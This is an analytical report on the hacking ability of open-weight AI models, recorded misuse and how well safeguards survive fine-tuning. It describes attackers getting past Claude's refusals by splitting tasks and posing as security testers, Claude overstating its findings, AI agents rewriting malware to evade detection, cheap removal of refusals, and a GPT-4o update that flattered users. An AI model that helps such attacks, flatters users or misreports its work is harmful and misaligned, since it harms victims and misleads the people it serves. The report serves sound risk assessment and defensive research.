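Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of models' hacking abilities from the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model on the index, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 (the successor to GLM-5.2), scored about as high as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better. The company released it in October and published its weights in November. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security than The Last Ones. Mythos 5 came out in June and was one of the two models that the US government considered dangerous enough to restrict that month. Five months later, anyone could download a model that was about as good at hacking.

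Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that on a small company network called Doing Life, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. These numbers are too small to show that the open model is better, but they support AISI's claim that the two are comparable. Each successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42. The model refused none of the tasks, and AISI didn't need to jailbreak or modify it.

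The networks again had no human defenders, and AISI said that the results don't necessarily show that either model could break into a well-defended network. Even so, K3.1 Pro's results make K3's scores much less reassuring. In July the best open-weight models were far behind the leading closed ones, but by December one had caught up with a closed model that was among the leaders in June, so K3's scores were no longer a good guide to open models in general.

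### Where the closed frontier stands

Closed models had also improved. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could break into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. A week before AISI published that result, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two closed OpenAI models had broken into the network in every run they completed.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it follows many good security practices and has no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run took about 15 hours and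 cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and took almost 43 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its networks before.

These results have limits too. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so ordinary customers wouldn't get the same help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The error makes it harder to know how the models would have done from outside, but the change since April, when a model completed The Last Ones for the first time, is still large.

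Tests on real software also show a large, though less complete, improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy tasks, compared with 14% for Sol, and 39% on hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any of the most difficult tasks.

AISI said the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models meet its "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI defines this as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. No open-weight model that AISI has tested has reached that level. If one did, the danger it added compared with earlier open models would no longer be small.

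### Whether the lag will last

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by four to seven months, one should match it between mid-March and mid-June 2027. This is consistent with the National Cyber Security Centre's assessment, quoted by Martin, that today's closed frontier is "likely to become available in open weight models in 2027".

The existing estimates don't justify much more precision than that.

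| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | General ability, models up to October 2025, using outside data | 4 to 8 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
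| AISI | Hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4 months to its release, 5 to its weights |

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in 2026 differ by about as much as the lag supposedly shrank between 2025 and 2026, so it is unclear whether the lag shrank. AISI itself now says only that the gap has "broadly held" since July. It is much clearer that open-weight models have become more capable. Even if the lag holds steady, closed models are improving so fast that attackers get much better open-weight tools every few months.

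Several things could lengthen the lag. American chip restrictions may slow Chinese developers. Closed developers are trying to prevent distillation, and a model is harder to copy when only a few approved customers can use it. The skills needed for Zero Energy might also be harder to reproduce than earlier ones.

Several developments could shorten the lag between closed and open models. An American company with plenty of chips could publish a model close to the frontier. Someone could also steal and leak the weights of a closed model, which would reduce the lag for that model to almost nothing. Developers could also train an open model specifically for hacking, or build a better harness around an existing one.

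The lag also doesn't indicate who can afford to run the model. If an open-weight model matches GPT-6.2 Astra next spring but is as large as K3, most people will have to use it through a hosting service until someone produces a smaller model that is nearly as good.

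## What recorded misuse shows and what it misses

Test scores show what a model could do for an attacker. Most of what the public knows about what attackers have done comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which search their services for customers who break the rules, ban them, and publish some cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Developers of open-weight models can't publish similar reports about copies that people run privately, because they can't see how those copies are used.

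A case is useful for judging marginal risk only if we know what the model contributed, what harm followed, and whether another tool would have worked as well. The companies usually describe the model's contribution in detail, but they often can't see what harm followed and rarely discuss whether other tools would have worked as well.

### An espionage campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

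The operators chose the targets. Their software then divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as checking whether a password worked, and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators approved the important steps, such as when to exploit a flaw and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours working through a victim's database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results.

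Claude often overstated its findings, and it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a major discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The group stole data, but Anthropic did not quantify the damage. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers already use, so a team of experienced hackers could have done the same work more slowly. Claude mainly saved the group labour. Anthropic thinks other frontier models would probably have behaved similarly, though it could see only activity on its own service.

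An open-weight model might not have been good enough for this campaign in September 2025. By June 2026, anyone could download GLM-5.2, which did about as well on AISI's narrow hacking tasks as a Claude model released months after the campaign. A similar group could now probably attempt a similar operation on its own machines. In 2025, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts and notifying victims, but nobody would be able to do that if the group ran a private copy of a model.

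### What closed models gave other attackers

The espionage campaign was unusual. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines what attackers more commonly do, using 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of the users developed malware with Claude's help. Only 54 used Claude to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network, which was the strongest sign of a dangerous user.

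Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score based on the user's threat profile, Claude's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for everyone who misuses Claude.

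Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more recent cases, from December 2025 to August 2026, and the harm in some of them is much clearer:

- A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. It also copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. When security software detected the group's malware, its AI agents rewrote the malware until the software missed it.
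- Criminals who appear to belong to ShinyHunters, an extortion collective, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.
- A lone French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 organisations, many of them connected to European politics, and got inside at least 14. The hacktivist then used stolen data to build a search engine for looking up people affiliated with a political movement by name.

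According to Anthropic, none of the hacking operations depended on an entirely new technique. OpenAI had similarly written in October 2025 that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods. Skilled teams could have carried out all these attacks without the models, but the hacktivist didn't have a team. If a shortage of skilled labour kept many people from attacking, a model that supplies that labour adds a lot of risk even without new techniques.

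These cases also show that a provider doesn't always know who is using its service. The hacktivist worked for a month with stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a paid service. The requests appeared to the provider to come from the keys' owners. Still, a provider can cancel a stolen key once someone notices the theft.

Google can also learn about attacks from the victims' side, because it owns Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers were using malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. Some of it requests code from Google's own closed model, Gemini, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026). By May 2026, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move from early experiments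 to "industrial-scale" use. Malware that depends on Gemini is vulnerable because Google can block its requests.

Fraud needs much less capable models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements and affectionate messages, and to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. Judging by their own records, they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. Many open-weight models can translate and write flirtatious messages perfectly well, so banning the scammers from ChatGPT probably did little more than inconvenience them.

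### Recorded misuse of open-weight models

The strongest evidence of harm from open weights concerns images. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) states that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The model produces the illegal material itself, so the harm occurs without anyone having to carry out a further attack.

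Open-weight image models seem to have substantially increased the risk of fake sexual images of real people, as Kapoor and colleagues concluded, because other tools are a poor substitute. It's harder to say by how much. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues note that harms such as fraud and non-consensual intimate images are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited.

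There are far fewer public cases of hacking with open-weight models. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, malware that used an open-weight Qwen model to write commands for collecting information from infected computers. The team suspected a Russian state group was behind it. The commands were simple enough that the attackers could have written them in advance, so the model added little. LameHug accessed Qwen through a hosted service, where the host could in principle see and block the requests.

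The following month, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, ransomware that used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b to write its code. It turned out to be a prototype from researchers at New York University. PromptLock is good evidence that someone can build such malware around a private copy of a model, but we can't infer from it how many criminals have done so.

Criminals also sell access to AI services advertised as never refusing a request. Some of these run on altered open-weight models, but not all do, so an advertisement for an "uncensored" model is weak evidence of what the service uses. WormGPT, which offered help with fraudulent emails in 2023, was reportedly based on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that a newer service, Xanthorox, relied on commercial APIs.

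A Chinese influence operation is a rare recorded case of someone using both closed and open-weight models. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The user's other reports described operations that ran AI models locally, including DeepSeek and Qwen.

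The campaign evidently continued after ChatGPT refused to help, though OpenAI doesn't establish that an open-weight model did the work instead. The campaign seems to have achieved very little. OpenAI found YouTube videos with no more than four views, and most of the posts it found on X got no response. Other parts of the wider effort were nastier, such as a fake obituary for a living dissident, but people can do such things without AI.

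Military use is harder to classify. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese developers used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. Anthropic found a China-based user developing software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, with Taiwanese targets in its default scenario. The user worked with Claude but had also connected the software to a model on an internal network. Anthropic doesn't name that model. The US government would certainly regard this as misuse, but the Chinese government presumably wouldn't.

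### The biology trial

There is no public record of an attack with a pathogen that an AI model helped make. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases of biological research with possible dangerous uses, but the users were working scientists and Anthropic doesn't claim they intended harm. In one case, filters on its stronger models confined a bird flu researcher to weaker ones, which Anthropic thinks greatly reduced the help the researcher received. In another, a reselling platform sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Filters like Anthropic's therefore do less good when an equally capable model without them is available.

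Experiments matter more in biology than in hacking because biology has so few real cases of misuse. The largest public experiment, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

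The participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, though none involved a dangerous virus. The researchers set goals but didn't explain how to reach them, and the participants had to work alone.

| Result | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
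| Completion rate the researchers had assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first row was the main result. Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, so the trial found no significant difference. With so few successes, it could easily have missed a real difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

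Other results suggest that the models helped a little. People with AI did better at growing cells, although for the full group the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the tasks, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6 times. These results are decent evidence against a very large benefit for novices using those models, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

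The models also frequently produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice might not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching someone.

All the models in the trial were closed, but the researchers used them without the separate classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial is more relevant to private copies than an experiment on an ordinary hosted service would be. Its age is a bigger problem than its use of closed models. Open-weight models trail closed ones so closely that the best ones people could download in December 2026 were probably better than any the participants used.

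Better models could fix some of what held the novices back, such as the incorrect sequences, but they can't supply manual skill. The trial doesn't show how much fixing those errors would matter. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, or the effect of models connected to specialised tools. A trained biologist might also benefit in ways that a novice can't. On the other hand, the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

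### Why reports of misuse can't simply be counted

Suppose people misuse hosted services 1,000 times in one year and private copies of open-weight models 1,000 times. Investigators detect 20% of the misuse on hosted services and 1% on private copies, so they publish 200 reports about hosted services and 10 about private copies. Anyone who counted the reports would think misuse of hosted services was 20 times as common, when the two were equally common.

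These numbers are invented, but the difference in visibility is real. OpenAI learned about the local copies of DeepSeek and Qwen because the user asked ChatGPT to edit reports that mentioned them. Anthropic learned about the private model in the air-defence project because the user was also working with Claude. If both users had worked only on their own machines, neither company would have had logs of their activity.

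We can't estimate total misuse from recorded cases unless we know what share investigators detect. Ten reports could mean 1,000 misuses if investigators detect 1% of them, but 50 if they detect 20%. Nobody knows the rate for private copies of a model, because measuring it would require counting the undetected cases too.

The companies' choices also affect the record. Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel cases for its September report, so they are not a representative sample. A company that hires more investigators will find more misuse even if its customers behave no worse. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that attackers increasingly seemed to be using several models, but it could describe in detail only what they had done with its own. A case may therefore enter the record as misuse of ChatGPT even though the attackers did much of the work with another model.

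Hosts of open-weight models could reduce this bias by publishing threat reports of their own, though that would still leave private copies out.

### Why missing evidence still matters

Supporters of open release can fairly reply that nobody is entitled to assume the other 990 cases exist, since the 1% detection rate in the example is made up. If critics explain every lack of evidence by saying the misuse is invisible, no evidence could prove them wrong.

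It's also unclear whether attackers prefer private copies. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to criticise American technology policy and data centres. The operators could have used Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI couldn't determine why they didn't. Perhaps ChatGPT wrote better English, or they didn't much care about getting caught. Either way, some people who could avoid monitoring evidently don't, so private misuse may be less common than critics fear.

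Serious attacks also leave evidence outside the model. A hospital knows when criminals have locked its files, and investigators can examine the malware they left behind. Criminals also make mistakes that expose them, and those who run private models presumably can too. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates exposed the address of a server used in the attacks, and OpenAI (2025) linked a set of ChatGPT accounts to Russian-speaking criminals partly because the criminals had posted evidence of their activities on Telegram.

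This is more reassuring if investigators can identify the model used in an attack as well as the attack itself. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 private misuses are major attacks, and that investigators have a 50% chance of discovering the model's role in each. If the cases are independent, investigators have about a one-in-a-million chance of missing all 20, so an empty record would be excellent evidence that there were far fewer than 20. But if the chance of discovery is only 5% per attack, they would miss all 20 about 36% of the time, and an empty record would be very weak evidence.

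The true figure probably varies with how the attacker used the model. LameHug contained the instructions it sent to Qwen, so anyone who analysed the malware could see that it relied on Qwen. If an attacker uses a private model to write ordinary malware in advance, the finished program may contain no sign of the model. The Russian group in Anthropic's report attacked people through hotel Wi-Fi, and Microsoft described the method publicly in July 2026. Two months later, Anthropic could work out what Claude had done because it had the logs. If the group had used a private copy of a model, no provider would have had logs.

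Identifying the model matters less for the worst harms. An attack that killed thousands of people would be impossible to hide and would prompt an enormous investigation, so the absence of any such attack is good evidence that open-weight models haven't yet caused one. A lack of recorded cases is much weaker evidence about fraud, harassment or small computer break-ins, which victims often don't report and the police may never investigate.

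The record is also always somewhat out of date. Anthropic disclosed the 2025 espionage campaign about two months after noticing it. Its September 2026 report covers activity up to August and includes no hacking with its Mythos-class models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Mythos 5 at hacking, became available to download only in November. If criminals began using it the week it was released, the first good account of what they did might not appear until well into 2027.

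## Whether a released model's safeguards can hold or be repaired

Suppose a month after a model comes out, a researcher finds an odd way of phrasing requests that gets it to give dangerous advice about viruses. If the model is closed, its developer can add a filter to block the phrasing the same day. The developer can also search its records for customers who have used the trick and suspend their accounts. Later it can train the model to refuse such requests and switch everyone to the new version. If none of this works, it can withdraw the model until it has a better fix.

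The developer of an open-weight model can also train and publish a corrected version, take down the old files, and ask hosting companies to switch. If they did, the fix would reach most users of a model as large as K3. But as Tse and colleagues point out, an update reaches private copies only if the people using them choose to adopt it. A company that has fine-tuned the old version may have to repeat that work on the new one, which gives it a reason to delay switching. Anyone who wants the advice about viruses can also learn from the announcement of the fix which version to keep.

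| Repair | Closed developer | Open developer | Someone running their own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a filter | Applies it to every customer | Publishes it for others to use if they wish | Applies it to their own copy |
| Retrain the model | Replaces the old version | Publishes a new version, while old copies remain | Fine-tunes their own copy |
| Suspend a user | Closes the account | Can do so only on its own hosted service | Controls who can use their copy |
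| Withdraw the model | Switches it off | Removes its own files and asks hosts to do the same | Can stop using it |

A quickly added filter may block one phrasing and miss the next, and AISI's tests showed that closed models' safeguards fail too. The closed developer's advantage is that it can keep making repairs, and each one reaches all of its customers.

But those customers have to wait for the developer to fix a fault, and its updates can introduce new ones. An update to GPT-4o, for example, made it flatter people excessively. A hospital running its own copy of an open-weight model can avoid such unexpected changes. If it discovers that instructions hidden in an email can hijack its assistant, its staff can add a filter that afternoon and share the fix with other hospitals. For faults that mainly hurt whoever runs the model, this may well be faster than waiting for a closed developer,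 but it does nothing to stop deliberate misuse.

Users can also damage safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless material weakened a model's refusals. A hospital that retrains a model to write better discharge letters should therefore check that the model still refuses the requests it refused before.

### Resisting prompts and resisting retraining

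Since the developer of an open-weight model can't repair copies already released, the safeguards it trains into the model have to work from the start. Open-weight models vary widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. Attackers with little skill got past its safeguards 98 to 100% of the time in every area.

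GLM-5.2 did much better when CAISI gave it 30 requests for help with plainly malicious hacking. It refused most of them, even when the testers used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit without stating a malicious purpose.

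Of the two models, GLM-5.2 is probably safer when used by people who rely on a hosted version or give up after a few jailbreak attempts. But CAISI warned that tests with prompts give only a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse, because anyone who runs it privately can remove its refusals. CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed.

Refusal training mostly changes whether a model answers a question and leaves its knowledge of the subject largely intact. Casper and colleagues note that developers find it hard to remove knowledge once a model has absorbed it. Someone who retrains a model to answer the virology questions it was trained to refuse therefore doesn't have to teach it any virology.

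An independent evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 from April 2026 shows that a model's resistance to harmful prompts is a poor guide to its resistance to retraining. According to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, the researchers came from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University and several other institutions. K2.5 refused 100% of the requests on standard tests of harmful prompts. An expert reduced the refusal rate to 5% with less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work.

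Even the 100% depended on which questions the researchers asked. They found that K2.5 refused significantly fewer requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons than GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, though its abilities in these areas were similar. A refusal rate also doesn't measure how good the answers are. Still, the result about cost is hard to dismiss. Some of the researchers had ties to Anthropic, which sells closed models, but K2.5's weights are public, so sceptics can repeat the experiment.

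The work took an expert, which might seem reassuring, but other people can simply download an altered copy that an expert has published.

Casper and colleagues think that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough retraining on enough data. Developers can at most hope to make this too expensive or difficult for attackers to bother, so whether a safeguard holds depends on who is attacking it. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) criticises developers for often not stating which attackers they have in mind, and proposes that they describe those attackers' technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing starts. Without that description, "the safeguards held" could mean that they stopped an amateur or a government laboratory.

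### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI specified its attacker when it tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing the weights in August 2025. Earlier developers of open-weight models had mostly measured how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests the wrong version, because a determined attacker will alter the model. They tried to do what a team would do if it had strong technical skills, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

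They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they used expert material about laboratory work and trained the model to research questions on the web. For hacking, they used 264 practice challenges like those in security competitions. They published only an outline of the procedure and did not release the altered models.

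Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and of OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold of danger, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help with creating a known biological threat. If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it was presumably below the threshold too.

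The extra training made a big difference in biology. One test requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and OpenAI estimated that human experts score about 20% on it. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI meant to release scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered version beat the estimated expert score, but it remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on all the others. The nonprofit SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the altered model scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1.

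The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. The altered model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. None of the models could break into any of five simulated networks without hints. Removing refusals made no difference because the original model hadn't refused any of the hacking tests. Most of its failures came from poor time management, trouble using its tools and giving up too early on approaches that were working, which had little to do with security.

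Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to what attackers could do in biology, but would not substantially advance what was already available. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish it.

The decision was reasonable on that evidence. The comparison put gpt-oss at a disadvantage in one way. OpenAI didn't give the other open-weight models the same harmful training, so their scores probably understate how dangerous their worst versions could be. But the test may also have understated the risk from gpt-oss, because the training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and an attacker might restore some of the biological material that OpenAI had kept out of the original training. OpenAI was also judging its own product, though it brought in SecureBio.

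The bigger problem is the test's age. If gpt-oss was bad at hacking because it was disorganised and gave up easily, a more competent model could do far better without any special training. That is roughly what happened. By November 2026 anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had broken into simulated company networks unmodified. Wallace and colleagues expected something like this, warning that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the High threshold. Other developers could usefully copy OpenAI's procedure, but they can't assume its conclusion about gpt-oss applies to their own models.

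### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Some developers remove dangerous material from a model's data before training, because nobody can extract knowledge the model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this safeguard withstands retraining. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute or at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open models.

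The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on all the available text and others on filtered versions. A simple program flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total in the main stage of training. A milder version used a second program in the final stage of training to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

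The researchers tested the models on questions about weapons-related biology that isn't dangerous in itself. The standard multiple-choice set was a poor measure, because always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46%. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never saw the options side by side. In this format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

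Next, O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, making up to 10,000 small adjustments to the weights. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added after training. Even retraining on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly disabled the safeguards added after training, but the filtered models still didn't know the biology.

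These are the most encouraging results for any safeguard that survives the publication of weights. But each attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps isn't very many, and that anyone who can run 100 could probably keep going. They think the main obstacle would be collecting good training material. The harmless dataset they used, similar datasets and the tests together cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might be much harder to assemble. That difficulty would stop most amateurs but might not stop a state weapons programme, which may have its own experts and records.

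The filtered models also answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, so a model connected to a search tool could find some of what the filter removed. An additional safeguard made the models worse at using such passages, but the researchers defeated every defence they tried by combining retraining with supplied passages.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made the same cuts, and found no clear difference in what the two could do in biology.

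Casper and colleagues suspect that whether filtering works depends on how the developer does it, but they say developers rarely publish enough detail to tell. Two differences between the cases might matter. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything on the subject, along with plenty of harmless text, while OpenAI left half of some datasets in place. OpenAI's gpt-oss is also a much larger model, and may have learned as much from the half that remained. If so, filters will have to become stricter as models grow. Neither experiment settles this, because O'Brien and colleagues studied small models that they hadn't trained to work as assistants, and tested them only on short questions.

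### Training a model in separable parts

If a strict filter removes everything about dangerous viruses from a model's training data, the model won't be much use to people developing vaccines against them. A developer could train one model with the virology data and another without it, but training a frontier model twice is extremely expensive.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get both from a single training run. Amodei mentioned this research, by AE Studio and Anthropic, in his July statement. The method adds small modules to each layer of the model, one for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology text, the virology module always learns from it, while the rest of the model learns from only about half of such texts. Most of the specialised knowledge ends up in the module, which the developer can then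 delete. An open developer could publish the weights without the module and offer the complete model to vetted laboratories through its own service.

The researchers tried this on a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Deleting a module weakened the model on that subject about as much as filtering the subject out of the training data would have, and left its other abilities nearly as good as before. Producing the same five versions by filtering would take five separate training runs.

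They measured this with what they call a compute ratio, which is how far through its own training an ordinary model was when it matched the tested model's accuracy at predicting text on a subject. If the ordinary model got there 60% of the way through, the ratio is 0.6. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for the subjects the developer keeps and 0 for those it removes. In these small models, the ratio for removed subjects doesn't get near 0, probably because much of the skill in predicting a virology paper is knowing how English works.

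The modules had their clearest advantage when the researchers labelled only half of the training text by subject. The ratio for the removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering, which left the unlabelled virology in the training data for the model to learn from. Roland and colleagues think that once a module starts to specialise, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. This could matter a lot because no developer can label trillions of words without mistakes.

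The evidence that the modules resist retraining is weaker. Roland and colleagues found that the modules held up about as well as filtering, but they retrained each model on only about half a million tokens per subject, while O'Brien and colleagues used roughly 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues say their test represents an attacker with limited resources, and they expect that one with more data or computing power could recover some of what they removed.

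It is also unclear whether the method works on large models. The separation improved with size in models of up to 5 billion parameters, but K3 is more than 500 times that size. The researchers haven't tested what happens when a developer trains the finished model to follow instructions, which might spread the knowledge through the model again. They also accept that if a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one, separating the two cleanly may be impossible. This is a serious limitation for hacking, where the overlap is large.

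### What developers can do before release

Casper and colleagues list several other steps a developer can take before publishing a model. It can train the model to make its safeguards harder to remove, though nobody has yet made this work reliably. It can attack altered versions of the model, as OpenAI did. It can also release the model in stages and mark the weights so that investigators may later recognise a copy.

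In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published a framework that uses such measures to sort models into three zones. A model is green, and its developer can publish it in full, if the risk is acceptable even after other people have altered it. A yellow model should go only to selected users at first, or stay on a hosted service while the developer considers whether to publish it. The developer of a red model should suspend its release.

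Because the zones depend on what attackers could turn the model into, a model that would be green as a closed release could be yellow as an open one. Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever they change how they release a model. Under that rule, a good safety record on a developer's own hosted service wouldn't be enough to justify publishing the weights.

Z.AI, which helped write the framework, released GLM-5.3 in stages in August. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, and then Z.AI opened it to more people through its API. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The hosted stage is useful partly because the developer can still make any repair that a closed developer could. If a customer finds a jailbreak during those weeks, Z.AI can retrain the model and publish only the corrected version.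 But ordinary customers can only send the model prompts, so they won't discover whether its safeguards survive retraining. The developer has to test that by retraining the model itself or giving the weights to outside testers. Tse and colleagues think auditors of open-weight models need this full access.

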